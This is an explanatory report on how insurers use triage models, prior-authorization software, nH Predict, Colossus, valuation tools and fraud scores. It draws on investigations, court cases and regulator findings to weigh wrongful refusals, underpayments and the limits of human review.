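In 2021, icare decided to replace the single claims company with several. The Audit Office of New South Wales found that icare had based this decision on outside criticism without analysing the specific causes of the earlier failure, so it was unclear whether the change would address them. By 2023, six companies handled claims and SIRA was auditing the first four weeks of claims every quarter, as *SIRA looks for icare new claims handling model to gain traction* reported. By the 2024 audit, return-to-work rates had stopped falling but remained below historical levels.

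### Predicting slow recovery or a lawyer

An insurer can predict delayed recovery with a model trained on the length of past absences. The most useful facts might include the type of injury, the worker's job, a delay in reporting and whether the employer could offer lighter duties.

Such a model can look accurate while missing many of the people it is supposed to find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers will recover slowly. The model assigns 200 workers to case managers, including 60 of the slow recoverers, and puts the other 800 in a light segment. Of those 800, 760 recover on time. The insurer can truthfully report that 95% of its light placements were right, even though 40 of the 100 workers who most need a case manager do not get one.

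An insurer can train a model to predict litigation in the same way, by labelling past claims according to whether the worker hired a lawyer. Some of the most useful predictors may be the insurer's own conduct, such as a late first payment or weeks without a call. Hiring a lawyer isn't evidence that a claim is weak, since a worker with a strong claim has good reason to hire one when the insurer doesn't pay.

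If a model gives the courier a 70% chance of hiring a lawyer, the insurer could use that score to help her, by having someone call her, explain her benefits and fix a late payment. It could also use the same score against her, by bringing in its own lawyers early, ordering a medical examination in the hope of disputing her injury, or pressing her to settle before she gets advice. A prediction of slow recovery can be used against a worker too. ACC's HICO tool, for example, is used to find long-running claims that staff could suspend.

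A defensive response can also make the prediction come true. If the insurer orders an examination and stops calling, the courier may hire a lawyer in response, and her claim will then enter the next set of training data as a correct prediction. If a helpful call settles her worries instead, the same score will look like a mistake. An insurer could test whether early calls help by randomly assigning similar claims to either an early call or ordinary handling. This would be fairer than testing the defensive response, because deliberately treating some workers more harshly would be hard to justify. Insurers could also keep the litigation score from whoever decides what the worker is owed, since it has no bearing on that decision.

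### A trigger that does not depend on a refusal

For 90 days, EML pays the wages of the courier in Empower and approves her physiotherapy, while her torn tendon goes unrepaired. She has received no adverse decision, so she has nothing to appeal, and a law that requires a person to approve refusals would not help her. She may not know that the scheme has segments. She could complain, but until 2023 icare had no way of tracking complaints that workers made directly to the claims companies, according to its then chief executive, Richard Harding.

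A refusal therefore can't be what triggers a review of her claim, and the obvious alternative is a missed recovery date. Placing her in Empower means predicting that she will recover within two weeks, and anyone can check on day 15 whether she has. The work would be manageable. If Empower took 60% of 60,000 claims and one in ten missed the date, staff would review 3,600 claims a year, or about 70 a week.

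icare's 2018 design already included automatic reviews at set times, yet wrongly placed claims still waited for months. Poor records may be part of the reason. EML had not been entering work-status codes for new claims, and software cannot spot a missed return date if nobody records who has returned. It would be safer to send a claim to a person unless someone has confirmed that the worker is back, so that missing information also leads to a review.

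icare later promised SIRA something close to this. Any worker continuously off work for more than seven days would get a case manager, unless the file clearly showed that she was about to resume her normal duties. Workers who never stopped working can't miss a return date, so icare also promised them a case manager if their treatment lasted longer than expected. Other events could bring a review forward, such as a request for surgery, a medical certificate that extends the absence, or the worker asking for one.

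An earlier trigger identifies a worker with a torn tendon sooner, but it also flags many people who would have recovered in ten days anyway. Their claims take up case managers' time, and in May 2019 case managers in the Support segment already had an average of 72 claims each, against a target of 65. Without more staff, many of the flagged claims would have waited in a different queue.

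## Automated refusal and termination of medical treatment

The software in icare's lightest segment approved low-risk physiotherapy but could not detect that a worker needed surgery. Utilization review guards against the opposite error, paying for treatment that the patient does not need. Insurers refuse such treatment as not medically necessary. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, covers care that is "reasonable and necessary" to diagnose or treat an illness or injury. Private health insurers and workers' compensation schemes apply similar tests. A compensation insurer can also refuse treatment that the patient clearly needs if it decides that the work injury did not cause the need.

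The consequences of a refusal depend on when the insurer reviews the treatment. If it refuses prior authorization, the patient usually has to pay or go without. If it refuses after treatment, the patient has already had the care and the dispute is about the bill. An insurer can also review a nursing home stay while it continues, and a refusal then ends payment for someone who may be unable to go home.

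According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, few insurers required prior authorization before the 1980s, and computers later made it practical on a large scale. Much of the evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a fixed government payment per member and must cover what traditional Medicare covers. In 2022, these insurers received over 46 million prior authorization requests and refused about 7.4% of them in full or in part. Patients contested fewer than one refusal in ten.

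### Matching treatments to diagnoses

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, checks some bills with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each test or procedure the system covers, Cigna has specified the diagnoses that justify it. When a doctor sends a bill after treatment, the software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. Cigna pays automatically if they match and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign the refusal.

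ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum examined internal Cigna records. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000. Former Cigna doctors said that they signed refusals in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds. A doctor signed each refusal, but 1.2 seconds is not enough time to review a claim.

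PxDx made it worthwhile to refuse small bills. In a conventional refusal, a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna simply paid many cheap claims. Before adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, so Cigna would have lost money if a nurse and a doctor had examined each claim. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

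Cigna (2023) responded that media reports had misrepresented a process that speeds up payments, and that its software was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In a fuller statement, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that its refusals make up less than 1% of all Cigna claims. Cigna also says that doctors can correct a diagnosis code and resubmit the claim, and that those in its network should not bill the patient for a refused service. It says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

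Cigna's percentages are consistent with ProPublica's count. If PxDx refused all of the remaining 6%, 300,000 refusals would mean it checked about five million claims in two months. Whether the software counts as an algorithm matters little to the patient, but the NAIC health survey's count of AI excludes fixed lists like this one.

Cigna was already paying every claim for the nerve test without review, so faster payment does not explain why it added the test. Cigna also says its medical directors review mismatched claims, and it told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say they could refuse claims without examining them. But it declined to answer further questions, so it has not explained how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds.

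A list of diagnoses works badly when a doctor orders a test to find the diagnosis, though it works well when the doctor already knows it. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

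### Predicting when care should end

The program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages this "post-acute" care for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, has owned naviHealth since 2020. The dispute is over whether insurers treat the estimate as a limit.

According to *Denied by AI* (2023), an investigation by the health news site STAT, the program takes details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and finds similar people in a database of six million patients. It then produces a six-page report with an assessment of the patient's mobility and mental capacity, a predicted length of stay and a target discharge date. STAT found that naviHealth had published no study of how well the predictions work in practice.

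Even an accurate average would be a poor limit. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 24 and 28 days in a nursing home. An insurer that stopped paying at their average of 16.6 days would cut off five of them too early, one by more than 11 days. Data on past stays may also be misleading, because they record when patients left, not when they were well enough to leave. If some patients left because an earlier insurer stopped paying, their short stays would lower the prediction for the next patient.

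The figure of 16.6 days comes from a prediction made for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress or use the toilet without help. Records obtained by STAT show that two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction to argue that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

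Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a nursing home stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted discharge date. An outside review organisation agreed with the insurer, but a judge ordered payment in full. By then, she had spent nearly three months in the nursing home and owed almost $40,000.

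Other claims about how insurers use nH Predict are harder to establish. According to Healthcare Finance News, STAT later reported that UnitedHealth had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a single stay of 16.6 days, that would allow a difference of about four hours, but individual stays could vary more if the goal applied to an average over many patients. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing in the Lokken lawsuit against UnitedHealth, patients allege that nH Predict was the main factor in decisions and that staff could not depart from it, while UnitedHealth says that doctors, not AI, made the decisions.

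naviHealth told STAT that it does not use the tool to decide coverage, only to advise families and care providers about what help a patient may need. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Walter's records are difficult to reconcile with a purely advisory role, because a naviHealth doctor used the prediction as a reason to end payment. But two patients cannot show how common this was, or how often doctors rejected a prediction.

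Shorter stays are not necessarily harmful. STAT notes that nursing homes had long increased their profits by keeping patients as long as possible. The Senate investigators cite studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than patients in traditional Medicare but did as well or better. Most of that research used data from 2018 or earlier. A prediction could reasonably prompt someone to check whether a patient is ready to leave, but the insurer would then have to examine the patient's condition before stopping payment.

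### Refusal rates in the Senate investigation

The Senate investigators obtained figures that insurers do not have to publish. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The table shows the share of admission requests that each company initially refused. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy, inpatient rehabilitation is more intensive, and long-term acute care hospitals treat people who remain critically ill.

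| Insurer | Year | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare | 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |
| Humana | 2019 | 7.1% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| Humana | 2022 | 6.3% | 51.3% | 61.4% |
| CVS | 2019 | 18.8% | 39.3% | 61.7% |
| CVS | 2022 | 19.7% | 48.1% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for the three kinds of care combined rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, while its rate for all kinds of treatment rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. A regulator looking only at the overall rate would have missed the change. The figures imply that annual refusals of skilled nursing alone rose from about 3,000 to 34,000.

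The evidence on whether nH Predict caused the increase is mixed. UnitedHealthcare began moving its post-acute reviews to naviHealth in 2021, but its refusal rate for skilled nursing had already nearly tripled in 2020, to 4.1%. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, yet its own rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019.

The table also covers requests for admission, but Walter and Millam lost payment after they were admitted. Notes in a January 2022 naviHealth presentation describe a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the notes were wrong if they suggested the algorithm decided admissions.

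Insurers have a strong financial reason to refuse this kind of care. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. CVS calculated that refusing requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million in 2018.

A high refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. The health department's inspector general examined a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's rules. Post-acute care was among the services most likely to be wrongly refused. KFF, a health policy research organisation, writes in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* that more recent inspector general reports found especially high refusal rates for this care.

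### Approving requests that fit a guideline

UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS told the investigators that their automation could only approve requests and that clinicians made every final refusal on medical grounds. Workers' compensation suits this arrangement because many US states adopt treatment guidelines, which set out what care is appropriate for an injury and when. The software approves requests that fit the guidelines and sends the others to a nurse. If the nurse cannot approve a request, a doctor reviews it.

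Suppose a warehouse worker strains his lower back, and two weeks later his doctor requests an MRI. Guidelines commonly advise waiting about six weeks unless there are warning signs, such as increasing leg weakness, loss of bladder control or a history of cancer. Most people improve in that time, and scans often show worn discs that are not causing the pain.

The software reads the procedure, the diagnosis and the date of injury. It sends the request to a nurse because only 14 days have passed since the injury, the guideline advises waiting 42, and the coded fields show no warning sign. It would have approved the same request immediately on day 43.

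In a scanned letter attached to the request, the doctor also mentions that the worker's right foot has begun to drag. A nurse who opens the letter can approve the scan that day. But if the nurse passes the request on without reading the letter, and a reviewing doctor sees only "day 14, no warning signs", that doctor will probably refuse it. The worker may then wait another four weeks, by which time nerve damage could be permanent. If the letter describes only pain, refusing the early scan is reasonable. The software produces the same output in both cases, so the decision depends on whether someone reads the letter.

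Insurers hope to save the time that reading takes. If the software holds 200 requests and a clinician spends ten minutes on each, the work takes about 33 hours. At the speed of PxDx, it would take four minutes. The reviewer in this example cannot catch an error without seeing the letter.

Software that can only approve requests may still lead clinicians to refuse more of them. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that either approved requests or set them aside for staff. According to committee minutes, cases moved faster and refusals increased. The explanation given in the minutes for the increase is that the original reviewers had missed evidence against the treatment. If that explanation is right, the extra refusals may have been correct.

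The insurer also chooses how readily the software approves treatment. CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found it approved too many cases the company thought should be refused. In 2022, CVS gave lower priority to a plan for fewer prior authorizations because the company would lose too much in savings.

There is very little direct evidence about automated treatment refusals in workers' compensation. No one appears to have published a count of them, or an investigation comparable to those of Cigna and UnitedHealthcare. ACC's HICO tool is the closest example, but it does not judge individual requests for treatment. The back-scan example therefore shows how a system could go wrong, but it cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

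Health insurance is an imperfect guide to workers' compensation because the insurers' incentives differ. A health insurer saves money if a patient gives up on a scan. A compensation insurer may have to keep paying wages while the worker waits, and four weeks at $600 a week is $2,400, which could exceed the price of the scan, so it has a reason to approve useful treatment quickly. But it may also suspect that the worker's disc was worn before the accident, and a guideline on when to scan cannot settle whether it was.

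### Medicare's WISeR programme

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a trial of AI-assisted prior authorization in six states on 1 January 2026, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Traditional Medicare had mostly reviewed claims after treatment. Under WISeR, private vendors use AI to assess requests for certain services before treatment. Providers can skip this step, but a vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

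CMS says a qualified clinician must review every refusal, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for records of the programme. There appear to be no public figures on how long these clinicians spend on a request or how often they disagree with the software.

Vendors earn a share of the savings they produce. CMS calculates a regional benchmark for each service, then applies a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment. EFF found that CMS pays vendors for requests they refuse unless an appeal reverses the refusal, and that low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10%. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS does not believe that this encourages refusals. In CMS's view, vendors have an incentive to make correct, clear and timely decisions because CMS monitors refusals and can cut their payments or remove them from the programme.

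The quality adjustment alone is probably a weak safeguard. For example, a vendor paid $100 per refusal would earn $100,000 for 1,000 refusals. If it made 1,200 refusals and lost 10% of its payment for poor quality, it would earn $108,000. The dollar amounts are invented, and successful appeals would reduce the total. But unless many patients appeal, the threat of removal probably discourages wrongful refusals more than the quality score does.

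The first results are worrying but incomplete. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a plan to correct its performance. CMS chose services it suspected were wasteful, so a high refusal rate might be partly justified. The count does not show how many refusals were wrong or what part AI played in them.

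The delays are clearer evidence of a problem. CMS says that vendors should respond within 72 hours, but they missed this target for many requests, and one went unanswered for 83 days. About a month before launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and would approve every request automatically until it was ready. Innovaccer gave changing requirements as one reason. The version history of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) shows that CMS was still revising the payment method nine days before launch and clarified the time limits for decisions in February. In March, Ohio providers were still complaining of waits of several weeks, and some described patients crying in pain.

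In June, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) published a letter asking CMS for approval, refusal, dismissal and appeal figures for each state, along with response times. These figures would make vendors easier to compare, but someone would still have to examine a sample of files to judge whether the refusals were correct.

WISeR will probably have a modest effect in its first year, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, because relatively few patients use the selected services. Most spending on these services goes to skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds. But in a planning document from June 2025, CMS considered adding MRI scans, cancer treatment and air ambulances later, and patients may be much less able to wait for these.

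## Software that sets fault and payment amounts

An insurer can also accept a claim and pay too little. Software may undervalue an injury or assign the claimant too much of the blame for a crash, and the insurer still records the claim as paid. Reducing a payment is an adverse decision, like refusing a claim, but it is harder to notice because few claimants know how much they should have received.

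### Pricing an injury with Colossus

Colossus is a program that suggests how much an insurer should pay for "general damages", mainly pain and suffering, after a car accident. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) describes how Allstate, a large US car insurer, used Colossus. The order includes an agreement between Allstate and state regulators.

The adjuster answers prompts about the injury, the treatment and the prognosis. Colossus compares the answers with about 600 injury profiles and applies about 10,000 rules to produce a severity score, from zero to hundreds of thousands of points. A curve then converts the score into a dollar range. The adjuster enters medical bills and lost wages separately, and the program adds them without assessing them.

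In the courier's claim against the driver who hit her, suppose the adjuster enters a shoulder sprain, six weeks of treatment and a doctor's note that she still cannot raise her arm. In this invented example, the program assigns 400 points, which the curve converts to between $5,000 and $6,000. If the adjuster overlooks the note, the claim might get 300 points and a range of $3,500 to $4,200. A missing entry can lower an offer even when the program applies every rule correctly.

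An error in a region's curve affects every claim in that region. Allstate had 119 regions and updated ("tuned") their curves every 12 to 18 months, using its own recent settlements. Under the procedure in the 2010 agreement, Allstate divides the total it paid by the total Colossus recommended. It generally adjusts the curve if the result is below 0.98 or above 1.02.

This keeps Colossus close to what Allstate pays, which may differ from what the injuries are worth. Suppose adjusters settle for an average of 95% of the recommended amount, so Allstate lowers the curve by 5%. If the same thing happens at four tunings in a row, the recommendations end up about 19% lower. The curve could also rise, because claimants who reject low offers push it up. But the procedure has no outside measure of value to stop it from drifting.

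Allstate also leaves some claims out of the calculation, such as those where it paid nothing or reached the policy limit. Staff can remove others if the payment was at least 50% above or below the top of Colossus's range and something outside the program's scope explains the difference. Their choices can raise or lower Colossus's later recommendations.

### What regulators found at Allstate

Regulators led by Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York spent 18 months examining Allstate's use of Colossus. They found "too much subjectivity" in the choice of claims used to tune it, according to ProgramBusiness' *Allstate Agrees to Pay $10M to States in Claims Handling Settlement*. The agreement is less critical. It calls for closer management oversight and a uniform way to decide how many claims to use in each region, but reports no evidence of impropriety in any particular choice.

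Steve Nachman of New York's insurance department said that Colossus had been a "black box to regulators". He added in PropertyCasualty360's *Allstate's Use of Colossus Cleared* (2010) that regulators had found irregularities in its use but no systemic underpayment. Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, said much the same to CLM, an organisation for claims professionals.

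The examiners spent more than 8,500 hours analysing data on nearly two million claims and doing related work, but they did not review individual claim files. The agreement therefore makes no finding about whether Allstate paid any particular claim correctly. Payment data can reveal odd patterns, such as one region paying much less than its neighbours, but they can't easily reveal payments that are too low everywhere.

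It is also unclear how closely payments followed the software. Allstate used Colossus for about half of its car injury claims and settled over 90% of those within an "evaluation range". An experienced employee set that range with the adjuster's input, and the regulators found no rule tying settlements to Colossus's figure.

Allstate agreed to provide $10 million, mostly to help regulators learn to examine claims software. It also agreed to audit the tuning of Colossus and to tell claimants that it might use the program. It could not require adjusters to settle based solely on the program's figure, or reward them for settling above or below it. Regulators were to check compliance every year until 2015. Allstate neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, and the agreement did not require it to compensate any claimants.

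The Consumer Federation of America, which had raised concerns about Colossus before the examination, noted that most insurers bought it after its vendor promised it would significantly reduce claims costs. The savings could come from resisting exaggerated claims or from paying less for genuine injuries, and the vendor's promise does not show which.

### Dividing the blame for an accident

The adjuster enters the claimant's share of the fault into Colossus, and the program reduces its recommended payment by that percentage. Insurers can use separate software to suggest the share. Such a tool typically uses information about the type of collision, the road layout and what each driver did to weigh the drivers' mistakes against each other, then converts the result into percentages.

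Suppose a driver pulls out of a side road, a car on the main road hits her, and her loss is $10,000. A witness says the other car was speeding, so the software puts her fault at 20% and the other driver's insurer offers $8,000. The insurer subtracts her share of the fault from the payment, so each percentage point reduces it by $100. If nobody enters the witness's account, the software might put her fault at 40%, and the offer would fall to $6,000. She would lose a quarter of her payment, but the insurer would record no refusal because it had accepted her claim.

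A small change can matter even more near a legal cut-off. In many US states, a claimant who is more than half at fault receives nothing, so moving this driver from 50% to 51% would cost her the remaining $5,000. In a few states, any fault could defeat her claim. An exact percentage can also seem more precise than it is, since two sensible adjusters could easily differ by ten percentage points on the same evidence.

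### Valuing a written-off car

When a car is too badly damaged to be worth repairing, the insurer usually pays its market value from just before the accident. The federal appeals court decision *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co.* (6th Cir. 2026) describes how State Farm did this in Tennessee. An estimator recorded the car's condition, and software from Audatex searched a large database for similar cars. If the software had only advertised prices, it reduced them to allow for haggling. It then adjusted the prices for mileage and equipment and averaged them.

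For Jessica Clippinger's 2017 Dodge minivan, the software found four similar vans advertised at $15,800 to $18,803. It subtracted about 5% from each price, or $790 to $940. After other adjustments, the average was $14,490, which Clippinger accepted. She later sued, arguing that the deduction made State Farm's valuations too low because online price comparison had largely ended haggling. State Farm argued that used cars usually sell for less than advertised, so it would overpay without the deduction. Both could be right about different cars, because a standard deduction is wrong for any car that the dealer sells at the full advertised price, even if other cars sell for less.

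State Farm responded by invoking appraisal, the policy's procedure for resolving disputes about value. Three appraisers valued the van at $14,432, $17,757 and $18,476. Two then agreed on the highest figure, and State Farm paid over $4,000 more. The haggling deduction was at most $940 per van, so it explains less than a quarter of that difference. The rest must come from other judgements, such as which vans to compare and how to allow for condition. Clippinger called State Farm's method sound apart from the deduction, but removing the deduction would still have left her payment well below the appraised value.

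### Class actions over the deduction

In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled 10 to 7 that Clippinger could not sue on behalf of about 90,000 other customers. The majority reasoned that even if the deduction was wrong on average, State Farm might have paid some customers full value, and a jury would have to examine each car to find out. Five other federal appeals courts had reached the same conclusion, four of them in cases against Progressive companies. In the Pennsylvania case, customers challenged a similar deduction that Progressive made using software from Mitchell International (Sellers, 2025, *Court blocks Progressive class action over auto total loss valuations*). A federal judge also declined to approve a class action against GEICO over written-off cars (Simpson, 2026, *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey*).

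The dissenting judges in Clippinger's case would have let a court rerun State Farm's own calculations without the deduction. They pointed to an Arkansas class action that used this method. In that case, Rose Chadwick's valuation report had taken about 9% off the price of each comparable car. In June 2025, a jury found that State Farm had broken its contract with her and the other class members. State Farm has since agreed to pay $15 million but denies the allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *State Farm Agrees to $15M Settlement for Underpaid Vehicle Claims* (2026). It stopped using Audatex in October 2021. Law360's *State Farm Says Insureds' $7M Fee Bid Ignores Case Losses* reports that State Farm also lost two class actions in Seattle over payments for written-off cars.

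The Sixth Circuit's ruling lets State Farm defend one formula against 90,000 owners separately. Few people will sue over $800, and appraisal costs money too, because each side pays its own appraiser and half the cost of the third. If the average shortfall were $500, the total would be $45 million, but no single owner might find it worthwhile to recover a share. The majority's concern about proof is still reasonable, since the three appraisals of Clippinger's van show how much valuations can differ. But that variation is also a reason to doubt that a standard deduction gives each customer the right amount.

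### Estimating repairs from photographs and price lists

Repair software multiplies the amount of each kind of work needed by a price from a database. Insurers have long used Xactimate to estimate repairs to buildings. Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, describes newer tools that assess cars and buildings from photographs. These tools can recommend whether to repair or replace an item and estimate the cost of each line of the job.

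For example, such a tool might use a photograph of a dented bumper to list a $400 part and five hours of labour at $60 an hour, for a total of $700. If the local garage charges $80 an hour, the owner is $100 short. The photograph also won't show a bent bracket behind the bumper. A garage that finds the bracket can usually ask the insurer for more money, but an owner who takes the cash and postpones the repair may not learn about it until much later.

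Insurers generally say that trained adjusters make the final decision when software could lead to an underpayment. Schwarcz doubts that this ensures an independent judgement, partly because adjusters who have seen the software's figure tend to move their estimates towards it.

### Cutting medical bills to the 80th percentile

An insurer can also use a price database to reduce a medical bill after treatment. In Washington State, insurers that sell personal injury protection, a type of car insurance that covers medical costs after an accident, must pay "all reasonable and necessary" expenses. Liberty Mutual compared each bill with charges for the same treatment in the same area, using a database from the nonprofit FAIR Health. It paid bills in full up to the 80th percentile of those charges and reduced higher bills to that level. For example, if ten bills were ranked from lowest to highest,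 it would pay the first eight in full and reduce the last two to the amount of the eighth.

Stan Schiff, a doctor, sent Liberty 20 bills over several years. Liberty cut one from $380 to $339 and another from $945 to $841.73, and it acknowledged that it had relied only on the percentile. Schiff argued that Liberty had to investigate each bill before deciding the charge was unreasonable. A lower appeals court agreed, but the Washington Supreme Court ruled for Liberty in *Schiff v. Liberty Mut. Fire Ins. Co.* (2024).

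The majority held that state law lets insurers set reasonable standards for investigating claims and does not require them to consider a doctor's qualifications. It said that comparing charges for the same treatment in the same area was relevant to whether a charge was reasonable, and that the database already included the bills of experienced doctors. The majority also rejected the concern that Liberty's cuts would gradually lower the benchmark, because FAIR Health records what doctors charge, not what insurers pay.

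Justice Stephens, dissenting, agreed that a database could help an insurer but said it could not replace an investigation. A patient's medical history or the urgency of the treatment might justify a high charge. Safeco, a Liberty subsidiary, used the 85th percentile, so the same charge could be reasonable at one company and unreasonable at the other. Stephens also saw nothing in the majority's reasoning that would stop an insurer from lowering its limit to the 70th percentile.

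The dissent is right that a percentile cannot show that a charge is unreasonable. When charges vary, roughly a fifth of them will be above the 80th percentile even if every doctor charges a fair price. Stephens's evidence about prices is weaker. She cited research linking an 80th-percentile rule in Alaska to higher health spending, but that rule set a minimum for what insurers had to pay, whereas Liberty's rule sets a maximum.

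Individual assessment could also easily have cost Liberty more per bill than the average of $72 it cut from Schiff's two bills. An insurer could pay small excesses in full and examine only the large ones. It could also ask the doctor to explain a high charge before cutting it.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has been more sceptical of averages in disputes over car repairs. In 2003, it allowed the owner of a damaged Porsche to claim a brand dealership's hourly rates rather than the lower regional average that the other side had proposed. In 2009, it allowed insurers to refer owners to a cheaper garage, but only if they name a specific one that the owner can easily reach and show that its work is as good.

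### The insurers' case for calculation

Insurers can fairly point out that people are inconsistent too. The highest and lowest appraisals of Clippinger's van differed by over $4,000, and adjusters may disagree even more about pain and suffering. Colossus should give the same recommendation for two claimants with the same recorded injury in the same region. The regulators who examined Allstate partly agreed, concluding that claims software can make decisions more objective and efficient.

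Price databases also make it harder for a garage or clinic to charge far more than its neighbours. Liberty argued that such tools control excessive billing and help it pay on time. Speed also matters to claimants. Someone who needs a car for work may reasonably prefer a fair offer this week to a slightly better one in three months.

But consistency helps only if the calculation is about right. Adjusters' mistakes go in both directions and partly cancel out across many claims, while an excessive deduction in the software lowers every payment it applies to. A consistent error is easier to correct, though, once someone finds it. The Arkansas jury could measure each customer's loss by removing one step from the calculation. Insurers could look for such errors by asking independent appraisers to value a random sample of claims without seeing the software's figures.

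### Which reductions a claimant can see

Schiff could compare the payment with his bill to see what Liberty had cut. Clippinger's valuation report listed the haggling deduction, though she accepted the offer before challenging it. The courier would have much less information, because the standard letter in the Allstate agreement tells claimants that Colossus may recommend a value for their injury but does not include the recommendation or the entries used to produce it. The courier could receive $3,500 without learning that nobody had entered the doctor's note about her arm.

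A rule that requires human review only for refusals would miss all of these reductions. Schwarcz proposes a broader rule that would require a person to review the claim and communicate with the policyholder before the insurer took any action that disadvantaged them. That could cover underpayments, but someone would first have to identify them, which is difficult when the claimant never asked for a specific amount. The proposal also concerns an insurer's duties to its own policyholders, so it would not cover the courier's claim against the other driver's insurer.

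## Fraud flags, with and without staff involvement

An insurer that suspects fraud can hold back a payment, refuse the claim or report the claimant to the police. It can't afford to investigate every claim, so it uses software to pick out suspicious ones. Michigan's unemployment insurance scheme provides the most detailed evidence on how often such software is wrong and how much staff improve on it. The state used a program to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, and most of the cases were decided without staff involvement.

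### How a fraud score works

The simplest checks compare records. Suppose the courier collects weekly compensation for her shoulder injury, and a payroll file lists wages from a second employer in the same weeks. The program can detect the mismatch, but it cannot determine whether she is working in secret or the second employer paid her late for shifts before the accident.

Other checks measure how unusual a claim is. Suppose workers with similar sprains have 12 physiotherapy sessions on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 4. A worker with 24 sessions has an anomaly score of (24 − 12) / 4 = 3, which is rare. The clinic may be billing for sessions that never took place, or the worker may have an undiagnosed tear that needs more treatment.

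Commercial products combine several checks. Jacqueline Huskey's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), which began a lawsuit against State Farm, describes a product from the vendor FRISS that uses the insurer's own rules, a model built from thousands of decision trees, a search for suspicious wording, and an analysis of links between people, businesses and claims. A claim that scores 50 or less can go quickly to payment. If the score is slightly above 50, an adjuster looks more closely and may need a supervisor's decision. A claim with a high score goes to designated staff. FRISS recalculates the score when someone adds details to the claim, and again before payment.

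While a flag holds up payment, the insurer may ask for receipts, interview the claimant or inspect the damage.

Fraud models are trained on past investigations, which can reinforce a bias. Suppose two neighbourhoods each produce 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent. An insurer that investigates 2,000 random claims in the first and 1,000 in the second will find about 20 frauds in one and 10 in the other. A model trained on those results could predict twice as much fraud in the first neighbourhood. Huskey quotes a warning to regulators from the Center for Economic Justice, an advocacy group: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." An insurer could check for this bias by investigating a small random sample of claims regardless of their scores.

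### Why most flags can be wrong

Fraud is usually rare, so even a good test can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A test that catches 90% of fraud will flag 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims. If it also wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, it will flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. Yet the test classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, so overall accuracy is as misleading here as in triage.

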